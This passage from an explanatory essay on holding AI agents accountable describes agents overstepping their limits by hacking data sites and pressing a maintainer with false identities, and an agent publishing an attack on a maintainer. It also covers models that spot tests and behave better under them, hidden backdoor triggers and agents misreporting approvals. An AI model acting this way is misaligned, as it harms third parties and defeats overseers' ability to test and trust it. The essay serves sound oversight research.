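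Wikis are unusually good sources of such evidence because they record every substantial edit, and this one also published server logs. Simon Willison, a software developer, summarised the timeline. Agents made test edits on a wiki's practice page on 11 May and began posting lists of links to DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed and removed some of the material on 2 June. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. It stopped on 22 June, then resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July.

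The most obvious clue to who ran the agents was their usernames. Around half appeared to refer to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which relays reporting by Reuters. But the usernames don't prove who ran the agents, because anyone can enter any name on a wiki.

Network addresses provided better evidence. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received visits from addresses that OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT's web-fetching tool. This suggested that OpenAI's models were involved, but it did not show that OpenAI had set the task, because an outside customer could have been running those models.

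The researchers had several reasons to doubt that a customer was running the agents. The agents used more than 3,700 names over about six weeks, and running so many would have been expensive for an outsider. Many of them were working on identical questions, in a format that looked like a training exercise or test but which the researchers could not find in any public collection. On 21 June, people began visiting the pages from network addresses registered to OpenAI, and the agents stopped posting the next day.

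The clues differ in which alternatives they rule out. The table gives invented probabilities for three of the clues under three hypotheses about who ran the agents.

| Clue | OpenAI | An unrelated operator | Someone imitating OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many names refer to OpenAI | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| The edits come from Azure | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| OpenAI staff visit just before the activity stops | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

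If the clues are independent under each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply. The names and the cloud addresses together favour OpenAI over an unrelated operator by 200 to 1. They don't help distinguish OpenAI from an imitator, with a ratio of about 0.9, because someone who wanted to incriminate OpenAI would choose suggestive names and could rent servers from Azure. The staff visits would be much harder for an outsider to arrange, so adding them raises the ratio against an imitator to about 18. An elaborate six-week hoax was also improbable to begin with.

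LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards* reports that OpenAI confirmed on Saturday 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as messaging boards. The company said that it needed to expand its disclosure practices and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

According to Outlook Business, Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the activity a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed based on its own analysis. OpenAI also denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and said the episode was unrelated to its agents' intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks. LBC notes that the company did not immediately answer questions about what it knew or why it had waited. The public traces could show that people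 at OpenAI had visited the wiki in June, but not what they concluded or whom they told.

### Following the traces to other websites

The researchers published their data, and others began using it to look for more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave the data to his own AI agent to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites by 10 September. Most of the finds were only a handful of posts, much of the activity had not been independently confirmed, and the volunteers had not connected most of the sites to any company. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

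*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July. Agents also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Another researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found traces on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showing that agents had requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times.

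Searching for known names and phrases is efficient, but it mainly finds agents that resemble those already discovered. Another company's agents might have used different names or none. The method also became less reliable once the data was public, because anyone could copy the phrases. A post that an archive captured before 4 September is therefore better evidence than one that first appeared afterwards.

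Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, looked at records from services that handle web addresses on other people's behalf. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 23 September 2026) examines one that scans web addresses for security and makes many of its reports public. It describes tens of thousands of requests that appeared to come from agents, mostly looking for ordinary statistics, and three attempts to break into public data providers, with no sign that any succeeded.

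Cable and colleagues linked two of the three attempts, on the data site Data USA and on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, to the agents on the German wiki, based on shared targets, tactics and timing. They did not make the same direct link for the third attempt, on a digital library at the University of New Mexico. Much of the wider activity on the scanning service also involved the data sources that the wiki agents sought, and it collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity.

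Cable and colleagues were fairly confident that agents were active from 6 March 2026 onwards, two months earlier than anyone had reported, but less sure about bursts of requests in November 2025 for theme park statistics and Thai government data. The November requests were less sophisticated and might have come from different agents, although they sought some of the same sources. On the day Transluce published its findings, the Australian prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues thought this infiltration probably overlapped with the incident they had found.

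A second investigation, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 30 September 2026), used a Portuguese web archive. It found more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on a single day in June. More than 10,000 of them carried a tag beginning with "oai". Nearly all of the tagged requests combined the same codes for a school year, a type of bullying and particular states. The codes matched a public Google benchmark question about which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to reported victims of race-related bullying.

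This match is strong evidence of what the agents were trying to do, since hardly anyone would request that combination by chance. It is much weaker evidence of who ran them, because anyone can download a public benchmark. The tag points towards OpenAI, but it is self-chosen, like the names on the wiki.

Cable and colleagues were more cautious about 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, including some failed hacking attempts. The tactics and dates resembled those of agents they had attributed to OpenAI, but they did not confidently attribute these requests to the company. Similar behaviour is a weak basis for naming an operator when several companies train agents on similar research tasks. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists later posts by volunteers, up to 14 October. Two of them give both the model and the operator as unknown. A third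 names models from MiniMax, Zhipu and xAI, but identifying a model does not establish who was running it.

### An agent with an anonymous owner

OpenAI was relatively easy to identify because it has registered network addresses, recognisable tools and many employees. An individual who runs an agent may have none of these. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice against AI.

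The code, the account and the blog were all public, so it was easy to connect the attack to the agent, but none of them revealed who was running it. Shambaugh says the operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as an experiment that had run with little supervision. Because the operator was anonymous, Shambaugh could not hold them to this explanation. He also could not check it against the agent's action record unless the operator chose to share a complete one.

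A signature from a pseudonymous key would not have helped him much, because it would have confirmed only that the same agent wrote the code and the blog post, which nobody seriously doubted. The companies that hosted the account and the blog might have held an email address or payment details, and a court could perhaps have ordered them to disclose these. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could help oversee agents that people run for themselves, but they have large deployments in mind, and a single agent on a home computer would probably go unnoticed.

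### What public traces miss

The surviving traces are incomplete even on sites that publish their history. DseWiki saves only edits of more than 64 characters, and another site that the agents used saves only those of more than 100, so some deleted pages cannot be recovered. Cable and colleagues had a similar problem with the scanning service, which allows private scans as well as public ones. They found no successful break-in but could not rule one out.

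Public posts also show little about why an agent acted. Researchers studying the German wiki could read what the agents wrote to each other, but not the reasoning the models produced before each post, which stayed with OpenAI. They could not tell whether the agents were being trained or tested. A message that reads like a plan to deceive might come from the agent's instructions, its training or another agent's post that it copied.

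Some apparent agents may be people. Moltbook, a social network that attracted wide attention in early 2026, claimed to have 1.5 million AI agents as members. The security company Wiz found that these agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and the news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent they liked. Anyone who assumed that agents wrote all the posts would have blamed the agents and their developers for anything people wrote.

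Public traces can also expose people who had nothing to do with the agents. The logs that helped identify OpenAI recorded the network addresses of everyone who visited the wiki. The researchers removed personal information from the copy they released, along with legitimate human traffic other than moderators' deletions of agent posts.

Most of what commercial agents do leaves no public trace. An agent that works inside someone's email, bank account or company database leaves records only with the operator and the companies whose services it uses. If the refund agent paid £250 without approval, no wiki or web archive would have a record of it.

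## What a set of outside tests can show

A customer who receives £250 without an approval reference can complain, but complaints don't show how often the refund agent breaches its limit. Outsiders can estimate this with an outside test, in which they send the agent their own requests and judge only the replies and payments they get back. They may find a breach nobody had reported. If they find none, they can still put an upper bound on the likely breach rate, though it is usually higher than people expect.

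### From a stated limit to a breach rate

The tester first chooses one stated limit, here the shop's £200 rule, and then writes the cases. Each case has an order, a reason for returning it and a script for the conversation. The tester also decides in advance what counts as a breach, which here means refunds of more than £200 on one order with no approval reference, excluding recalled products.

The tester runs the cases against the live agent and records the date, the conversation and every payment. The tester then waits a few days before judging the outcome, because a refund may arrive late or in parts. The estimated breach rate is the number of breaches divided by the number of cases, so three breaches in 300 cases would give 1%. The count misses any unapproved refund that arrives with a false approval reference.

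### What zero breaches rule out

Suppose the tester runs 300 cases that resemble a random sample of the shop's requests and finds no breach. The estimated breach rate is zero, but an agent that breaches its limit once in a thousand requests would usually pass the same test. A more useful figure is the highest true rate at which a clean result would not be very surprising.

If the agent breaches its limit in a share *p* of requests, and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no breach in *n* cases is:

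(1 − p)^n

The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which this probability equals 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large *n* this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The result is known as the rule of three, and Kaur (2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Medical researchers use it for complications that have not yet occurred in a trial, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

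| Tests, all clean | Highest breach rate not ruled out | Breaches at that rate in 50,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 497 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 5 |

After 300 clean tests, the agent could still be making almost 500 unapproved refunds a month. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes nearly 30,000 tests, more than half of the shop's monthly traffic.

The probability that the true rate lies below a 95% bound depends partly on what one believed before the test, so it need not be 95%. The choice of 95% is a convention, and a lower confidence level requires fewer tests. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to software trained by trial and error, and says that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to bound the failure rate at 5% with 90% confidence. Reaching 95% confidence would take 59.

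When breaches are rare, a clean result can be weak evidence that an agent has a lower failure rate. Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to compare failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 for a set of 520 tests. By her formula, a clean result is only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, it is almost 14 times as likely at the lower one, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would be expected to fail about five of the 520 tests.

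For the same reason, one breach in 520 tests would favour a breach rate of 0.5% over one of 1%. That breach would still show that the shop had broken its absolute limit, so the tester should report both findings.

### Repeated cases count for less

The formula assumes that each test is independent of the others. Testers often write a few scripts and reword them, however, and an agent that handles one version correctly will probably handle the rest correctly too. Suppose the 300 refund claims come from 30 scripts, each reworded ten times. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, where *m* is the number of cases per script and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of cases from the same script:

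design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With a modest correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 300 tests provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. Using 158 in place of 300 raises the bound from 1% to roughly 1.9%. Kaur treats this substitution as an approximation and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly.

The problem is more extreme when an expert adapts each message to the agent's last answer. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages. A second trial would require starting again without using anything learned in the first.

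### When the judge misses breaches

A person or program also has to judge the outcomes. If the judge catches only 80% of breaches and finds none in 300 tests, the 0.99% bound covers only the breaches it would catch. Dividing by 0.8 gives a bound of about 1.24% on all breaches, or 621 in 50,000 requests.

Checking the £200 limit mostly requires adding up payments, so a judge should do better than 80%. The shop's other possible limit, on rejecting valid claims for faulty goods, is harder to check because the judge has to follow the whole conversation. Many testers give this work to a language model.

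Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared an automated judge with human reviewers on an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of conversations, the judge caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it marked none as failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. These included problems with the contents of a customer's basket and with confirming an order, which people can often spot only by comparing several messages.

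The judge had flagged many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the system that decided whether a conversation passed never used those notes. That system failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't answer or broke a fixed rule. A tester therefore needs to check the whole process, preferably by inserting some known breaches and seeing whether they appear in the final count.

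If a judge caught 22% of breaches, 300 clean tests would put an upper bound of about 4.5% on the breach rate. This calculation is only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues measured the share of recurring problems caught in one small batch, not the share of individual breaches. If the judge caught no breaches, a clean result would provide no bound.

A judge can also report breaches that didn't happen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction, which for breaches becomes:

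true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (specificity + sensitivity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real breaches that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of compliant cases that it passes. If the judge flags 3% of cases, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, the breach rate corrected for the judge's errors is about 1.3%. If its sensitivity is only 22%, the corrected rate is 5%. Both estimates would fall to zero if the judge flagged 2% of cases, so when the judge is weak, a small change in the count greatly changes the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this instability. The tester also has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample that people have checked.

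### Choosing which cases to test

A bound applies only to the kind of cases in the sample. If the agent mishandles claims written in Welsh and the tester writes only in English, even a million tests would not reveal the problem. Kaur states formally that, without an assumption linking test cases to real use, a clean result places no upper limit on the failure rate in real use.

She found this problem in practice when she compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user requests. The test prompts were much more similar to one another than to the real requests. They could still be good tests of deliberate misuse, because the real requests came mostly from ordinary users.

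A random sample of the shop's requests would be representative but inefficient. If 2,000 of the 50,000 monthly requests are for more than £200, a random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them, and only those 12 could reveal a breach of the limit on a single claim. Stratified sampling, which divides the requests into groups and samples each separately, would work better. If 300 tests of claims above £200 reveal no breaches, the bound is 1% of 2,000 claims, or about 20 breaches a month instead of 497. Smaller claims need their own sample because split refunds can also breach the limit.

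To estimate the breach rate across all requests, the tester multiplies each group's rate by its share of the traffic and adds the results. Outsiders rarely know these shares, so an operator that wants useful outside tests should publish them. Dividing the requests into too many groups leaves too few tests in each to set a tight bound. If the tester splits 300 tests equally among five groups and finds no breaches, the upper bound on each group's breach rate is nearly 5%.

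In adversarial sampling, the tester looks for cases likely to make the agent fail, for example by imitating a customer who is determined to get an unapproved refund. If 30 of 100 such attempts succeed, the limit is unreliable against that kind of customer, but that doesn't mean the shop makes unapproved refunds in 30% of requests. Estimating the monthly number of unapproved refunds would require knowing how many customers try to get one.

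A failed adversarial campaign can be better evidence of safety than thousands of ordinary tests if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe agent. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so it is nine times as likely to fail against a safe system as against an unsafe one. If it succeeds against 85% of safe systems, the ratio is only 1.5. Testers can learn how well a method detects unsafe agents by trying it on one known to have the fault. For the refund agent, they could build an imitation that ignores the £200 limit, though it might not fail in the same way as the real agent.

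### Reading a count of ten in 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an unusually informative count of failures in its *Incident Report* of 4 August 2026. The report covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

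Ten in 122 is 8.2%. A Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%. This calculation assumes the runs were independent, but some agents reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left online, so one breach could make another more likely. The interval therefore understates the true uncertainty.

The rate of unsanctioned actions also differed widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. The overall rate would therefore have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 seemed to perform unusually poorly on tests of related behaviour.

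AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, but most were part of one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Dividing 19 by the 122 runs would not give a failure rate, because one run could contain several actions.

The test conditions differed from those in which customers use these models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope, but some agents behaved the same way even when they had the information they needed. AISI also had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people. It says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against reading the count as a failure rate for commercial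 AI.

A later AISI experiment shows how much the measured rate depends on the scenarios. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, each beginning with a summary of earlier failed attempts at the challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did, although some models with low rates often suspected a test. The 60% figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 21%, because the scenarios differed and the researchers counted a narrower kind of action.

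The original count is still strong evidence that these agents could take such actions without anyone asking them to. That gives a company deciding whether to connect a similar agent to the internet a good reason to restrict what the agent can reach. But the refund shop's customers can't use the count to estimate how often the shop's agent will exceed £200.

### Cost, permission and harm to others

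AISI ran the agents itself and could read their full records. Someone testing another company's live agent has less access and needs a real order to make an honest £250 claim. Three hundred such orders would cost £75,000, and 29,956 would cost about £7.5 million. Most of that money should be refunded, but the tester would still lose the postage and the time spent. Inventing orders or faults would be cheaper but could amount to fraud.

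The shop may also ban repeated testing in its terms of service, or its fraud system may block an account after a few large claims. Opening new accounts to continue could break the terms again. If the tester asks permission first, the shop might treat the test accounts more carefully than ordinary ones. As a compromise, the shop could authorise a testing period while an independent third party keeps the list of test accounts and shares it with the shop only afterwards.

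Tests can harm people who never agreed to take part. If the refund agent works as promised, it sends every claim above £200 to an employee, so 300 test claims would delay real customers. Agents with wider access can do more damage. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a case from Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models. Models mistakenly given internet access broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company in the test. In October, a volunteer writing on Transluce's site described agents that tried to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency during public benchmark runs. AISI now plans tighter network controls and monitoring that can stop an agent during a test.

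In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to commit to protecting outside researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. Companies would agree not to sue these researchers or suspend their accounts. The protection against suspension matters because a researcher who is safe from a lawsuit can still lose access halfway through a test.

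Attempts to provide this protection through law have had limited success. In October 2024, the US Librarian of Congress declined to exempt generative AI research from the ban on circumventing digital locks. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' control over access, which an exemption would not change.

Voluntary commitments can address that problem. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security researchers, introduced a safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action and make limited exceptions to their terms of service. But an agent often depends on several companies. The refund shop could authorise a test of its own agent but could not waive the rights of the model's developer or the payment provider.

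## What outside tests cannot settle

A tester with permission, enough money and an accurate judge would still face problems that more tests may not solve. The refund agent may recognise a test and behave better than usual, or the shop may change the agent afterwards. The agent may break its limit only on an input no tester would think to send. It may also misreport what it did in its messages.

### When the agent recognises a test

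The zero-failure bound assumes that the agent treats a test like any other request. Suppose instead that it breaches the £200 limit in 1% of real cases, but recognises 90% of tests and always keeps to the limit in those. Its breach rate under testing is then 0.1%, and the probability that it passes 300 tests without a breach is 0.999^300, or about 74%. If it recognised no tests, that probability would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%.

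| Share of tests recognised | Chance of 300 clean tests | Likelihood ratio | Clean tests needed for a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9% | 20 | 299 |
| 50% | 22% | 4.5 | 598 |
| 90% | 74% | 1.35 | 2,995 |
| 99% | 97% | 1.03 | 29,956 |

A tester might start out thinking that an agent is equally likely to be one that never breaches or one that breaches in 1% of real cases but never in tests it recognises. After 300 clean tests, the tester should be 95% confident that the agent never breaches if it recognises none of them as tests, but only 57% confident if it recognises 90%. Testers rarely know even roughly what share of tests an agent recognises, and extra tests don't help without that knowledge.

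Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored highest among their own company's models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no ability to recognise tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

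These scores measure what a model can do when someone asks it directly, but not whether it considers the question unprompted or then acts differently. The evidence on behaviour is mixed.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If recognising a test reduced the refund agent's breaches in the same proportion as Fable 5.2's, an agent with a 1% breach rate outside tests would pass 300 tests about 54% of the time.

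By contrast, OpenAI found that models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a gap of between 10 and 37 percentage points for the six models in the study. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 24% of real ones. Their guess about the test's purpose mattered more than whether they recognized the test. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, and 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately.

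A third result suggests little effect either way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. But models don't always say when they recognize a test. Anthropic says its Mythos 5 model recognizes tests at a significant rate and that this recognition is "not always verbalized".

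Developers can look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for a later model, Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, Anthropic's reviewers found internal signs that it took the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that the card barely estimates which way those choices went or by how much, so readers can't tell whether to adjust the test results up or down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model too often mentioned being tested.

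Outsiders' best remedy is to make tests hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Simulations are often recognizable because their tools respond inconsistently, even when developers build them from real conversations. Someone who buys a kettle from the refund shop and returns it avoids this problem, because the order and the payment system are real. The tester's messages could still look artificial, which testers can check by mixing them with genuine complaints and asking a language model to pick them out. Li and colleagues regard a model's performance when asked directly like this as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly.

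A tester can also measure the effect of recognition by announcing the test in half of the cases, as peralice did. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, so a clear difference would count against a Claude-based agent. The method works only for fairly common breaches. At a rate of 1%, 150 unannounced cases would produce one or two breaches, too few to distinguish from an announced half with none. If the two halves match, the agent may have recognised the unannounced tests as well.

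### When the agent changes after the test

A test result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested, and outsiders may not know whether the shop or the developer has changed the agent since.

Researchers have developed statistical tests of whether two interfaces serve the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the interface under suspicion, several times each. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both contain the same piece of text. If S is the average similarity of answers to the same prompt, the distance between the two sources is:

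D = S(copy, copy) + S(interface, interface) − 2 × S(copy, interface)

If the two sources serve the same model, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, so D is close to zero. The researchers calculate the value of D that an honest interface would exceed by chance 5% of the time, and raise an alarm only above that value.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test's median probability of detecting a real change was 77.4%. The changes included compressing the model's weights and adding a hidden watermark to its text. The test was much less likely to detect a mild form of compression. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three in four swaps between some versions of Meta's Llama.

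Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial interfaces to Llama models, with a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. The test flagged eleven as differing from the weights Meta had released, when chance alone would produce less than one alarm on average. An alarm doesn't prove fraud, because compression or a badly implemented setting can cause one. Some interfaces, though, were as far from the real model as a different model would be. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose interfaces passed. They disclose this in the paper and say that no audited company saw the results before publication.

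*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could use a cheaper model for some requests, chosen at random, or detect benchmark questions and treat them differently. For this reason, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) calls for audit prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

Honest providers choose different settings, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's choice of words, which makes testing harder. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, adapted both earlier tests to tolerate this variation. With 200 requests, neither could then detect a provider that replaced 10% of its answers. Their own method measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model, corrects for settings that affect all the answers together, and counts the answers that still stand out.

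They tried the method on 26 honest interfaces, and none set off a false alarm in more than 6.9% of audits. When a provider substituted 10% of its answers, the median detection rate was 99% across 16 combinations of model and test conditions. The rate was much lower when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one such case, the method detected the substitution in 33% of audits and raised false alarms in at most 3.5%, so an honest provider was at most 1.5 times as likely to pass as a dishonest one. In another, it almost never raised an alarm, even when the provider replaced a quarter of its answers. The researchers work for TokenRhythm Technologies and were testing their own method.

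These methods are hard to apply to the refund agent. API-TAIL requires the advertised model's weights, which rules out most GPT and Claude models. It also raised an alarm in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer audits of an interface that openly added its own system prompt. Almost every agent has a system prompt, and outsiders can't copy the shop's. They therefore couldn't tell from an alarm whether the shop had switched to a worse model or had only told the advertised one to be polite.

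Passing a test isn't conclusive either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao's test on unofficial resellers of well-known models, and notes that a pass covers only the samples tested and does not certify that the seller is serving the right model.

Comparing the agent with itself is more practical. Gao and colleagues suggest using answers from an earlier date as the reference, so a tester could save the refund agent's replies to a fixed set of questions and repeat those questions every week. If each weekly check has a 5% false-alarm rate, an unchanged agent would have a 93% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year. Lowering the rate to 0.1% reduces that chance to 5%, but the check will miss more real changes. An alarm could also have an innocent cause, such as a new returns policy, so an alarm would be a reason to ask the shop what had changed and to run the refund tests again.

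Comparing answers can miss a change in permissions, because an agent that gains the power to pay £500 unaided may give exactly the same answers as before. Digital credentials often have the same gap. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent certified for writing and testing code that acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace while its certificate remains valid. Zhou proposes putting a fingerprint of the complete tool list in the certificate, so that any change to the list would invalidate the certificate. Hardware attestation could help show which model is running. Both methods require the operator's cooperation, and without it a tester would have to make the £250 claims again.

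### Triggers that no tester would find

Suppose the refund agent pays any claim without approval if the message contains a particular ten-character code of letters and digits. There are 36^10 possible codes, or about 3.7 quadrillion. A tester sending a thousand messages a second would take more than 100,000 years to try them all, but someone who knew the code would need only one message.

Ordinary customers would almost never type the code by accident, so a bound on the breach rate in ordinary requests would still be correct, but it wouldn't apply to requests from someone who knows the code.

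Cleverer searches than trying every possibility, such as looking for small changes in the agent's replies, may also fail to find the code. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. A malicious developer can take any classifier and produce an altered version with a hidden trigger, and even a tester who can query both versions cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ.

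The proof assumes that unforgeable digital signatures exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the tester has realistic computing power and can only send inputs and read outputs. Looking inside the model may therefore help, but not always. For one training method, and under a further cryptographic assumption, a trigger can provably stay hidden even from someone with the complete model and its training data.

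The theorem shows that such triggers are possible but doesn't estimate how common they are. It also assumes that the developer hides the trigger on purpose. Adversarial testing has a better chance of finding a weakness that an agent picks up by accident during training, because nobody designed the weakness to be hard to find.

The best protection is to enforce the limit in the payment system, so that a hidden trigger can't make the agent pay even if it changes what the agent writes. Outsiders can't confirm that the system enforces the limit without exception, but anyone who used a trigger to get money would leave an unusual payment in the payment provider's records.

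### When outsiders have only the agent's word

Suppose the agent tells a customer that an employee approved her £250 refund. It could write the same sentence if no one had, so she cannot tell from the wording whether it is true. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) argues more generally that a supervisor who sees only a model's text, and has limited means of checking it, cannot reliably distinguish honest answers from plausible fabrications. Mason and Anand used software to check that their conclusions follow from their definitions, so whether the argument applies in practice depends on whether its premises fit real systems.

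The first premise is that the model's answer depends only on the question. In their example, the question is what a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto concluded about mitochondrial decay. If the study exists, an honest model should give the study's conclusion with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for error. If the study doesn't exist, the model should decline to answer with at least that probability. One fixed set of probabilities can't meet both requirements when ε is below 0.5, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1.

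The arithmetic is right, but the argument requires one unchanging model to be honest in two different worlds. In a world where the study exists, it may be in the model's training data, and the model would then have different weights. The premise fits the refund agent even less well, because the agent looks up each order before it answers. Mason and Anand acknowledge that a system with access to documents could in principle behave correctly in both cases.

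The proof therefore adds a second premise, that checking some fabrications takes more resources than the supervisor has. The supervisor then rewards those fabrications the same as the truth, so the model cannot learn from those rewards to treat them differently. This describes the case of the customer and the supposed approval well. But the proof doesn't seem to rule out that a model might learn honesty from claims someone can check and extend it to claims nobody can. The premise also fails if the supervisor occasionally carries out one of the more demanding checks.

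The third premise is that additional judges don't help, because each sees only what the previous one passed on. Mason and Anand exempt a judge who goes back to the original answer, and their proof assumes that judges cannot ask further questions. An outside tester can go back to the original answer, ask further questions, and choose questions whose answers are already known.

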